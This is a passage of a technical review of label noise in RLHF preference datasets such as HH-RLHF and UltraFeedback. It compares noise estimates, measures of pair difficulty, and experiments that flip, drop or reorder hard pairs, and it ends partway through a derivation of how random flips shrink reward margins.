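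Much of this results from the red-teaming set-up, in which each conversation continued from the more harmful answer and so got worse with each turn. Yeh and colleagues describe pairs in which both answers explain how to kill birds or cheat in exams, and others in which both go off topic, for example to television shows.

The worker had no way to reject both answers. If one set of instructions for cheating is vague and another is detailed, most people could say which is worse. Yeh and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they argue that the choice must be arbitrary because nothing justifies calling one answer more harmless than the other.

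Another possible cause of the reward models' low support for the labels is that these models mostly score an answer's overall quality, whereas the workers judged only harm. If one answer is nonsense and the other is fluent but slightly risky, the nonsense can be the correct choice for harmlessness even though a general reward model prefers the fluent answer. In such cases, flipping the label to match the committee would make it wrong.

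Yeh and colleagues still treat the two problems differently in HH-Clean, the cleaned dataset they built from the committee's votes. This makes sense, because a label that both people and models reverse should be handled differently from a correct label on two bad answers.

### Why noise estimates range from about 25% to 39%

Several estimates of noise in HH-RLHF are close to 25%. Wang and colleagues' ensemble and Xu and colleagues' single reward model both gave negative margins to about a quarter of the pairs. In the committee of eight, a majority opposed the label on 25.8% of pairs (no model agreed with the label on 7.1%, and one to three agreed on 18.7%). The committee's result is the most informative because it used outside models.

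Using a language model as the judge gives a slightly higher figure. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better, without using the original labels. On the training pairs, GPT-4 chose the same answer as the label at least three times in 51,714 cases, chose the other answer at least three times in 20,938, and split evenly in 2,368. Excluding the even splits, it disagreed with about 29% of the labels. Liu and colleagues also set aside pairs whose chosen answer was toxic, which were common in the harmlessness test data.

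The four samples show only how consistent GPT-4 is with itself. A judge who decided each of four votes by coin toss would split evenly on 37.5% of pairs on average. GPT-4 split evenly on only 3%, so it can have been guessing this way on at most about 8% of pairs. The students had no preference in 20% of their judgements, so GPT-4's consistency is weak evidence of whether people find a pair clear.

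None of these disagreement rates is itself a flip rate, because the judges also make mistakes. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and the judge errs independently on a share $j$ of pairs, the two disagree with probability

$$D = \varepsilon(1-j) + (1-\varepsilon)j$$

A disagreement rate of 25% means a flip rate of 25% only if the judge is perfect. If the judge errs on 15% of pairs, the flip rate is about 14%. If the judge errs on 25%, the labels could all be correct. The estimated flip rate can also be too low, since a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the workers will agree with their wrong labels.

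*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested for label noise by randomly flipping labels in four datasets and training reward models on them. As more labels were flipped, the models' predicted probability that the chosen answer would win fell towards 50% sooner with HH-RLHF than with most of the other datasets. The paper suggests that HH-RLHF may have been noisier to begin with. But it also finds that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback. Predictions for similar answers would also start nearer 50% and reach it sooner even if the labels were correct, so the experiment can't distinguish wrong labels from ambiguous ones.

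*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (May 2026) calculated its 39% estimate differently, using Cleanlab, a program that uses a model's predictions to find examples whose labels look wrong. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples, or 38.97%. The training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples, so Cleanlab apparently checked single answers, each labeled good if a worker chose it and bad if a worker rejected it.

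This treats a label that only compares two answers as a grade for each one. Even if every label were correct and the program sorted answers perfectly into good and bad, it would still report noise. When a pair has one good answer and one bad one, both labels look right. When both answers are good, the rejected one looks mislabelled, and when both are bad, the chosen one does. The share of flagged answers is therefore half the share of pairs whose answers are both good or both bad. If 78% of pairs were like this, the program would report 39% noise.

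Harmful chosen answers are common in the harmlessness part, where Chehbouni and colleagues found 43.7% of the chosen answers they read to be harmful. If the labels on those pairs are right, both answers are harmful, and a program that grades each answer on its own should give even the chosen one a low grade.

Results for other datasets fit this explanation. The same method estimates 3.6% noise for HelpSteer and 6.1% for UltraFeedback, where annotators rated each answer separately. For SHP, a dataset that ranks pairs of Reddit comments by their votes, it estimates 47.8%. The method would give SHP and HH-RLHF high figures even if their labels were no noisier than those of the other datasets, though they may well be noisier.

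## Whether an easily learned pair has a correct label

Collecting ten votes on every pair is expensive, so researchers often judge labels by watching a model learn them. If the model soon scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, they treat the label as correct. If it never does, they suspect the label is wrong. This works when workers' mistakes are random but fails when many workers make the same mistake.

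"Easy" also means different things in different papers, and some of these meanings have little to do with whether a label is right.

### What each measure of ease depends on

| Measure | How researchers compute it | What the pair's own label does | Available before training? | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-ratio | From the starting model's probabilities for the two answers | Sets the sign only | Yes | Length and fluency |
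| Implicit reward gap | From a public DPO-trained model and its starting point | Sets the sign only | Yes | The public model's preferences |
| Rating gap | By subtracting an AI judge's ratings of the two answers | Nothing, since the ratings determined the label | Yes | The judge's opinion |
| Ensemble margin | From ten reward models trained on the dataset | Sets the sign and, for training pairs, influences the models | No | The pattern that most labels follow |
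| Learned step | By checking a held-out pair after every DPO update | Decides which ranking counts as learned | No | How quickly the model picks up the pattern |
| Validation loss | From DPO models trained on the other half of the data | Decides which ranking counts as low loss | No | Much the same as for the learned step |

The ensemble margin, the learned step and the validation loss all come from models trained on the other labels in the dataset, so they can show whether a label is consistent with the rest. The reference log-ratio can't show this, because it comes from the starting model, which was not trained on any of the labels. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* uses a public version of Llama 3 that has already had preference training, so its measure shows whether a pair fits that model's preferences.

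The rating gap can't reveal a wrong label. In UltraFeedback, the answer with the higher rating automatically became the chosen one, so the gap is never negative. If the judge badly overrates the worse answer, the label is wrong, but the large gap makes the pair look especially easy. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* uses the rating gap because the ratings already come with the dataset. HH-RLHF has no such ratings, so a developer would first need an AI judge to rate the answers.

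Researchers have compared only a few of these measures directly. Gao and colleagues matched the learned step to the validation loss. They also compared the gap between GPT-4's ratings of the two answers across their easy, medium and difficult groups. The gaps overlapped heavily, so the pairs with the largest gaps were not reliably the easiest for the models to learn.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared the reference log-ratio with the ensemble margin on HH-RLHF. The two measures probably disagree often, since the log-ratio mostly reflects length and the margin reflects the dataset's labels. Wang and colleagues have published their margins for the dataset, so the comparison would take fairly little work.

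### Large score gaps predict what workers choose

The best evidence that easy pairs have correct labels is that Anthropic's reward models are well calibrated. Workers choose the higher-scored answer about as often as the score gap predicts. Bai and colleagues held out 35% of the data, instead of their usual 5%, to have enough pairs for this check.

When a calibrated model scores one held-out answer 4 points higher than another, about 98% of workers' labels should favour the higher-scored answer. A label that does so is very unlikely to be a misclick, because a misclick would usually favour the lower-scored answer.

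Calibration also gives less reason to suspect that the hard pairs are mislabeled. If a calibrated model ranks 70% of held-out pairs the same way as the workers, it also predicts that workers will choose the lower-scored answer in about 30% of pairs. Many of those choices may reflect the workers' real preferences.

However, these models predict workers' choices, which can be wrong. Suppose that 70% of workers prefer an answer with an invented link to an honest answer without one. A perfectly calibrated reward model then scores the answer with the invented link 0.85 higher. Improving the calibration of a less accurate model would only make it reproduce the workers' error more exactly.

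Some evidence suggests that the workers' choices mostly follow a good pattern. Anthropic had previously written a separate set of comparisons to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic's reward models picked the better answer in 86% of them, while another research group reported an average human score of 75%. The models learned this from the workers' labels, so those labels can't be mostly arbitrary.

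In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In four datasets of mostly general requests, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, which contains only programming tasks. The researchers suggest that syntax errors and missing features make the better answer more obvious. But in some of the programming pairs, the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more commentary, so a model can fit those labels by learning to add comments.

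### Mistakes that are easy to learn

In Anthropic's separate comparisons, the reward models confidently ranked the worse answer higher in a few pairs. In each of these, the assistant admits ignorance in the better answer, while the worse one is thorough, sophisticated and misleading. The worst case is a question about how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the worse one, it claims to have found its information on a government website, then says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes.

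Bai and colleagues point out that Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading answer, whereas the reward models had trained only on answers written by language models. The models may have failed because the answer was unlike their training data. But the workers' labels could also have trained them to score confident answers highly, since workers often preferred answers with dead links.

If this preference is common enough, a reward model learns it. Pairs whose labels favor an answer with a dead link would then have positive margins and low validation losses, so neither measure would flag them. The labels that look like mistakes would be those from the few workers who checked the link and chose the other answer.

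The same label can also look right or wrong depending on the rest of the dataset. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and that models trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness. The pair whose chosen answer refuses to give a singer's home address is among the easiest in HH-RLHF for Wang and colleagues' ensemble. A model trained only on helpfulness labels would probably score the answer with the address higher, and a researcher using that model might flag the refusal as mislabelled.

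Since about 73% of HH-RLHF is helpfulness data, some harmlessness pairs may look mislabelled only because they follow the less common standard. This should be less of a problem with bigger models. As Anthropic's reward models grew, they became better at judging both qualities at once and depended less on the ratio of the two kinds of data.

Length is another possible shortcut. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models tend to favour verbose and heavily structured answers. A model with this bias will easily fit labels that mark the longer answer as better. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this affects which pairs count as easy. They trained models either on all of UltraFeedback or only on the half with the lowest validation loss, then measured how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's. A second version of this win rate corrects for the judge's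 preference for longer answers.

| Starting model | Training data | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | All pairs | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The correction raised the scores of the models trained on all pairs and lowered the scores of those trained on the easiest half. This would be expected if training on the easy pairs had led the models to write longer answers, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers. But most of the improvement remained after the correction, so training on the easy pairs apparently led the models to write answers that the judge rated higher for other reasons, with some extra length as a side effect.

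### The pairs with the strongest preferences

Wang and colleagues trained one of their ten reward models only on the tenth of the HH-RLHF training set with the highest ensemble margins. Some of the models trained on pairs with smaller margins were more accurate. GPT-4 agreed with almost all the labels in the highest-margin group of validation pairs, so the top tenth of the training set should have had the cleanest labels.

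The training loss on the top tenth fell rapidly to nearly zero while the validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was learning surface patterns. In the pair about the singer's address, for example, a reward model could reproduce the label by favouring answers that begin with "No". That rule would also work for many refusals of dangerous requests, but it would not help to compare two recipes.

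Wang and colleagues did not identify the patterns, so other explanations are possible. The top tenth may contain only a few kinds of pair, which would give a model too little variety to learn from. Lack of variety can't be the whole problem, though, because the same pairs produced a much better model when Wang and colleagues softened the labels. Softened labels mark each choice as probable instead of certain, so the training loss can no longer approach zero.

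So even if nearly all the labels in the top tenth of pairs by margin are correct, these pairs may not teach a reward model much about harder comparisons. A high margin is better evidence that a label is correct than that the pair is useful for training.

### Finding label errors in classification data

Researchers were using training behaviour to look for wrong labels before they applied the idea to preferences. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, developed a simple version for classification, where a model assigns each example to one of a fixed set of categories. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, for several passes through a dataset. After each pass, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's label, and averaged these probabilities:

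$$\bar p_i = \frac{p_{i,1} + p_{i,2} + \cdots + p_{i,E}}{E}$$

Here $p_{i,e}$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label of example $i$ after pass $e$, and $E$ is the number of passes. Swayamdipta and colleagues call this average the example's *confidence*, and the standard deviation of the same probabilities its *variability*. Wang and colleagues' preference strength is also an average, but of margins from ten models instead of probabilities from $E$ passes.

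Most examples were "easy to learn", meaning they had high confidence and low variability. The "hard to learn" examples had low confidence and low variability, and many of them had wrong labels. One mislabeled example comes from WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which a model fills a blank with one of two names. In this example, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy because one of them is careless about their work. The model has to name the careless one, and the label is wrong because it gives Amy instead of Cynthia.

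To test whether low confidence reveals mistakes, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande and retrained the model. Its confidence in the flipped labels fell. In a small test, a simple classifier that used only the confidence score separated flipped from unflipped labels perfectly. But they had flipped labels only on easy examples, where a reversal stands out most. The result is therefore little evidence that low confidence reveals mistakes on unusual examples or mistakes that many annotators share.

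They then applied the classifier to the original labels of WinoGrande and SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample from each dataset without seeing the original labels.

| Dataset | Examples | Flagged as mislabelled | Flagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous | Unflagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
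| WinoGrande | About 40,000 | 31 | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | About 500,000 | About 15,000 | 76% | 4% |

Low confidence is therefore a useful warning sign. But the check counts mislabelled and ambiguous examples together, so it doesn't show how many of the hard examples are mislabelled. And because the classifier flagged so few examples, most of the bad labels may be among those it didn't flag. In SNLI, there would be about 11,000 bad labels among the flagged examples (76%) and about 19,000 among the rest (4%). These figures are rough, since the 4% comes from only about 50 examples.

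### What changes with preferences

A WinoGrande question has one correct answer, so a label that goes against the general pattern is usually wrong. In a preference pair, the label may go against the pattern because the worker wanted something different. We can't use a model's confidence to tell such a label from a mistake.

Confidence also seems to be a weaker sign of human agreement when the labels are preferences. Swayamdipta and colleagues had labels from five annotators per example for part of SNLI. The annotators mostly agreed when the model's confidence was high, and often disagreed when it was low. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on preferences, pairs on which annotators were strongly opposed had a smaller score gap than other pairs only about half the time.

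Swayamdipta and colleagues averaged over several passes on the same examples, but a reward model trained on HH-RLHF begins to memorise individual labels after the first pass. With more passes, mislabelled pairs would gradually start to look easy. Gao and colleagues avoid this by using held-out pairs for their measures.

Easy examples were not the most useful ones in classification either. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on different thirds of WinoGrande:

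| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on a separate test of the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments on preference data, the hardest pairs made models worse. Hard examples can be useful in other datasets, though some easy ones are still necessary. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the 17% of WinoGrande with the highest variability, it learned nothing, but replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones was enough to make training work. The results may differ partly because WinoGrande's creators checked its labels rigorously, so its hard examples contain relatively few mistakes.

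### How many easy pairs could be mislabelled

Whether an easily learned pair has a correct label depends partly on whether workers share their mistakes. Suppose a reward model has learned a pattern that picks the better answer in 90% of pairs, and that 75% of the labels match the pattern, roughly as in HH-RLHF. The matching pairs are the easy ones. If workers make mistakes at random, they must mislabel about 19% of all pairs to produce this match. The match would also be 75% if workers followed the model's pattern 75% of the time, whether or not it picked the better answer.

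| | Random mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the model's pattern | 75% | 75% |
| Easy pairs with a wrong label | 2.5% | 10% |
| Other pairs with a wrong label | 67.5% | 90% |
| Share of all wrong labels that are on easy pairs | 10% | 25% |

When mistakes are random, an easy pair's label is more reliable than the model, because the label is wrong only if the worker and the model both make a mistake independently. Their agreement is no extra evidence that the label is correct if they share the same mistakes. The label is then right exactly as often as the pattern they both follow, so if that pattern picked the better answer in only 80% of pairs, 20% of the easy labels would be wrong. Real workers probably make both kinds of mistake. The calculation also assumes that every pair has a better answer, but many don't.

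If a pair is easy to learn, its label is consistent with the rest of the dataset. The label is probably correct if the pattern it shares with the other labels is correct for that kind of pair. There is little reason to doubt the label when the chosen answer gives useful advice and the rejected one offers nothing, but much more when the better answer depends on facts that workers didn't check.

All eight of Yeh and colleagues' outside reward models agree with the label on 37% of HH-RLHF pairs. These labels are probably more likely to be correct than labels on pairs that are easy only for models trained on HH-RLHF, because a habit peculiar to Anthropic's workers is less likely to appear in all eight models. But all eight could easily share a preference for confident or long answers. Someone would have to open the links and check the facts in a random sample of the easy pairs to find out how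 often such preferences produce wrong labels.

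## What happens when the hardest pairs are flipped, dropped or kept

Gao and colleagues read a few hard pairs, which is too few to show what most of the hard-to-learn pairs are like. Researchers can test thousands of pairs at once by reversing the labels of the hardest ones, or leaving those pairs out, and checking whether the trained model improves. However, the results are easy to misread.

### When reversing labels helps

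Suppose a researcher flips the labels on a share $s$ of a dataset. Among the flipped pairs, a share $w$ had wrong labels, a share $c$ had correct ones, and the rest have no better answer. The share of wrong labels in the whole dataset then changes by

$$\Delta = s\,(c - w)$$

If one answer in every pair is better, flipping a set of labels helps only when more than half of them were wrong. The table shows four possible tails, assuming all labels outside the tail are correct.

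| What the hardest 40% contains | Wrong labels at first | After flipping the 40% | After dropping the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% wrong labels | 28% | 12% | 0% |
| 30% wrong labels | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Only correct labels | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Only pairs with no better answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If all the wrong labels in a dataset are in the tail and make up 30% of it, flipping the tail more than doubles the errors, because 70% of its labels are then wrong. So if flipping the tail doesn't improve the model, that doesn't show that the tail's labels were correct. We learn even less when dropping the tail improves the model, because dropping it removes wrong labels, ambiguous pairs and pairs beyond the model's ability all at once.

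Getting more than half of the flips right is hard. Researchers can test a method by reversing some labels on purpose and checking whether the method finds them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a language model's margins to flag suspicious pairs, and at most half of the flagged pairs had reversed labels. The method therefore gives suspicious pairs less weight instead of flipping them.

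*PLC-DPO* (2026) reports a similar difficulty after reversing 20% of the labels in its training data. Its method estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and a reversed pair got a higher estimate than an unmodified one 73% of the time. If the estimates in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, flipping the 20% of pairs with the highest estimates would correct about 8.5% of the dataset's labels but make about 11.5% wrong, raising the share of wrong labels from 20% to 23%. These tests may somewhat understate how well such methods detect wrong labels, because some of the unmodified labels were probably wrong already.

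### Flipping and dropping AI-rated pairs

Gao and colleagues ran their flip test on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a curated set of about 7,000 pairs with answers rated by language models. They sorted the pairs by validation loss, reversed the labels on the hardest 40% and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from the easiest pairs to the hardest. Even with the labels reversed, the model got worse when it reached the hard pairs.

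They conclude that label noise is not the main cause of the decline. The result is evidence against the view that most of these labels are wrong, but it would also be unsurprising if 30% or 40% of them were wrong. If a pair requires a distinction that the model can't make, the model learns nothing useful from it, whether or not the label is flipped.

In a second test, they used an outside reward model, ArmoRM, to find and flip suspicious labels in the larger UltraFeedback dataset. They compared this with their own method, Selective DPO, which trains only on the half of the pairs with the lowest validation loss. In the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Arena-Hard is similar but has harder questions.

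| Training | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 10.4% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| DPO after ArmoRM's flips | 15.4% | 10.9% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
| DPO on the easiest half | 27.1% | 17.0% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

Flipping improved all four results, but by less than one percentage point each. ArmoRM may have flipped few labels, or introduced almost as many errors as it corrected. Dropping the hardest half helped much more. Without the length correction, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16 points. Most of this gain came from leaving pairs out, since presenting the remaining pairs in order of difficulty rather than at random made little difference.

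Some of the dropped pairs were evidently useful. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Mistral model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and only 14.5% after training on the easiest half of the pairs. When Gao and colleagues kept the easiest 60% instead, the score rose to 28.6%. They point out that mathematical pairs tend to be difficult, so dropping the hardest pairs removed much of the mathematics from the training data. They also found that the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept, so part of the drop in score was due to formatting. Even so, the score probably wouldn't have nearly doubled if most of the restored pairs had been labeled wrongly.

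Gao and colleagues don't rule out label noise altogether. They found that hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback than in the curated Argilla set, and they link the difference to known labelling mistakes in UltraFeedback.

### Flipping a quarter of HH-RLHF

Xu and colleagues got a clearer benefit from flipping the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that their reward model disputed. They also flipped the disputed 20% of labels in OpenAI's dataset of Reddit post summaries. Then they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each version of the labels.

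The baseline was the same Qwen model before DPO. It had already learned to imitate the chosen answers in HH-RLHF or, for the Reddit posts, human-written summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' answers to 4,000 test prompts per dataset and was told to prefer answers that were good and as concise as possible.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
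|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |

With 4,000 prompts, the 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be explained by chance in sampling the prompts, though differences between training runs could add some uncertainty. The 0.8-point gain on the summaries could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. By Claude's standard, this is probably true on HH-RLHF.

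Flipping a minority's honest labels, like correcting mistakes, gives the model a more consistent pattern to learn, as in the earlier example of long and short answers. A judge who shares the majority's taste will prefer the result, so a better result after flipping doesn't show that most of the flipped labels were mistakes.

Training on GPT-4o's labels did no better than training on the workers' original ones. This also suggests that the dataset doesn't contain many obvious mistakes, since GPT-4o would presumably have corrected those too. However, GPT-4o may have introduced as many bad labels as it removed.

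Flipping doesn't always help on HH-RLHF either. When Wang and colleagues flipped the lowest-margin labels, reward models trained on those pairs did better on validation data. But when Yeh and Li flipped labels using a version of the same ensemble method, the resulting chat models had a lower average reward. Flipping the labels that outside reward models chose raised the average.

### Imitating the chosen answer in close pairs

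Other researchers keep the hard pairs but change how the model learns from them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* introduces MixDPO, which sorts the pairs in UltraFeedback by the gap between the AI ratings of their two answers. The model first trains with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, starting with the largest. It then trains on the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate the chosen answers and doesn't use the rejected ones.

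DPO can make both answers less probable when they are very similar, a known problem that SFT avoids. The paper compares MixDPO with ordinary DPO and with Selective DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| DPO on the easiest half (Selective DPO) | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
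| DPO, then SFT on close pairs (MixDPO) | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard. With Mistral-7B, the corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 5.1% to 7.7%, and the Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

These results don't show that the labels on close pairs are correct, because SFT doesn't compare the two answers and the model can learn from a good chosen answer even if the rejected one is just as good. The paper also found that the SFT stage counteracts DPO's tendency to make answers too long, which may explain why the corrected score improved so much.

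The benefit also depends heavily on which pairs get SFT. When the researchers raised the threshold to 1.5, about 30,700 pairs moved to SFT and the uncorrected win rate fell to 2.6%, lower than before any preference training. When they swapped the closest tenth of pairs with the next closest tenth in another test, so that the closest pairs got DPO instead of SFT, the corrected score fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. Either SFT on the closest pairs is especially useful, or DPO on them is especially harmful.

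A smaller experiment suggests that DPO on close pairs can make a model worse. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose answers had identical ratings. The model's uncorrected win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both answers were good and to 7.6% when both were bad. Mistral-7B improved slightly, though from a very low starting point.

### Training on pairs that another model opposes

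*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* uses a public Llama 3 model with preference training to score both answers in each pair. It subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and keeps the tenth of pairs with the lowest results. It then trains other models on these pairs with their original labels.

The paper describes the selected pairs as having small gaps, but it ranks gaps by signed value, so a gap of −5 comes before a gap of 0. If the public model scores the rejected response higher in at least 10% of pairs, the method keeps only pairs of this kind. These should be the pairs most likely to have wrong labels.

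Yet training on them worked fairly well. A reward model with 2 billion parameters, trained on the selected tenth of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, reached 70.5% accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. It reached 68.0% when trained on a random tenth and 71.1% when trained on the full dataset. If most of the selected labels had been wrong, training on them should have produced accuracy below 50%.

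By contrast, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the lowest tenth by ensemble margin and found that it did worse than chance. They tested on held-out HH-RLHF pairs rather than RewardBench, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The public Llama 3 model may score these pairs poorly, in which case many of the lowest gaps are scoring errors. Its scores are sums over tokens, so they can depend on length as well as quality. But length doesn't explain the whole benefit of choosing the lowest gaps. On Skywork, another preference dataset, choosing the longest tenth gave 73.0% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for the tenth with the lowest gaps.

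The benefits for chat models were small. Across four datasets, DPO on the selected tenth raised the length-corrected win rate by 0.9 to 1.3 points over DPO on a random tenth. On Skywork, even the random tenth beat the full dataset, so some of the selected tenth's advantage over the full dataset does not depend on which pairs the method selected.

### Keeping every pair but changing the order

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep all the pairs and train on them in stages, from simple prompts with clear differences between the answers to complex prompts with close answers. They measure a prompt's complexity by generating ten answers to it, scoring how predictable each answer is to a separate language model, and checking how much the scores vary.

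On UltraFeedback, their best fixed order raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.6% to 35.1%. Training in the same number of stages with randomly assigned pairs gave 27.8%, so the order itself seems to matter. They also update the reference model when the chat model has moved too far from it, which may prevent some of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw on hard pairs.

These results show that a model can improve when the hard pairs are kept, but not that those pairs caused the improvement. Testing that would require comparing the full sequence with one that stops before the hardest stage.

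### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from their different definitions of "hard". MixDPO treats pairs with close ratings as hard, so a mislabeled pair with a large rating gap counts as easy. Li, Geng and colleagues use the absolute difference in quality, so a pair with a clearly better answer counts as easy even if its label is reversed. Both studies examine how to train on close pairs, and neither is a good test of how many labels are wrong.

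The other studies mostly select pairs where a model disagrees with the label, which is a better way to find labeling mistakes. None of them selects pairs by the reference log-ratio, which Chen and colleagues used to explain why DPO leaves many rankings unchanged. Their explanation could therefore be correct whatever the flip tests show.

The share of labels flipped probably matters a great deal. Suppose 80% of the labels are wrong in the hardest 5% of a dataset, 20% are wrong in the next 35%, and the rest are correct, so that 11% are wrong overall. Flipping only the hardest 5% would reduce this to 8%, while flipping the hardest 40% would raise it to 29%. This pattern would fit the earlier evidence that wrong labels are most common among the very hardest pairs. It would also explain how flipping the hardest 40% could fail even though two of the three hardest pairs that Gao and colleagues printed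 seem to be mislabelled. Flipping the Argilla labels in steps of 5% would be a fairly easy way to check.

The datasets also differ in who labeled them. Each HH-RLHF pair was labeled by one crowdworker, who could click the wrong button or forget that they were supposed to pick the more harmful answer. The AI judge that labeled UltraFeedback is much less likely to make either mistake, so flipping should help more on HH-RLHF, and it did. But the Reddit summaries also have human labels, and flipping those brought little or no benefit.

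Reward models also disagree with similar shares of human and AI labels. In *PLC-DPO*, an outside reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 AI labels from UltraFeedback. Yeh and colleagues found that 25.8% of the human labels in HH-RLHF were opposed by most of their eight reward models. Djuhera and colleagues found such disagreements in most of the task categories they examined. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different reward models. Still, if tired workers' mistakes caused most of the disagreements, we would expect a much larger difference between human and AI labels.

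Model size is a weaker explanation. Flipping helped a 3-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF but did not help a 7-billion-parameter one on the Argilla set. The reward model that did well on pairs with low DPO gaps had only 2 billion parameters, though on a simple version of the capacity argument, a small model should benefit least from hard pairs. The ordering method of Li, Geng and colleagues improved AlpacaEval 2 scores by 6.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.7 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with larger models needing slightly less help with difficult pairs, but the difference is small. The flip tests used models far smaller than today's leading chat models, so they can't show whether a more capable model would learn from the same labels.

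The choice of judge may have changed some conclusions. The Argilla flip test used ArmoRM to score the models. If ArmoRM tends to favour the same answers as the language models that rated the Argilla data, it will tend to give lower scores to models trained on flipped labels, whether or not people would agree with the flips. The measured benefit of dropping hard pairs also depends on the judge. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Llama-3-8B gained 6.7 points after correcting for length. With GPT-4.1, its corrected score fell by half a point, while its uncorrected score rose by almost 14. Selective DPO may therefore have made that model's answers longer and improved them less than the first result suggested.

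The models that select pairs can also share a bias. In *PLC-DPO*, when a label that the outside reward model disputed was compared with an undisputed one, the disputed label had the higher estimated chance of being wrong 78% of the time. The two methods may have found the same mistakes, or they may share a bias.

Human evaluation would help separate these explanations. Li, Geng and colleagues had three people compare answers to 300 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluators preferred the model trained in order of difficulty in 58.3% of comparisons and the ordinary DPO model in 27.0%. This supports training in order of difficulty, but the evidence that flipping labels in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback improves models still comes from AI judges.

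## How label noise changes what reward models and DPO learn

When Xu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, the resulting chat model's win rate rose by less than five points. Either many of the labels they reversed were originally right, or models can learn well from data with many wrong labels. When researchers test the second possibility by reversing labels to add errors, accuracy usually falls only a little until they reverse about a third of the labels, but margins shrink much sooner. A short calculation explains both results.

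### Random flips shrink the margins but keep the order

Let $p$ be the share of careful judges who prefer the first answer in a pair, and suppose a random process reverses each label with probability ε. A recorded label favours the first answer either because a judge preferred it and the label stayed as it was, or because a judge preferred the other one and the label flipped:

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

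Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

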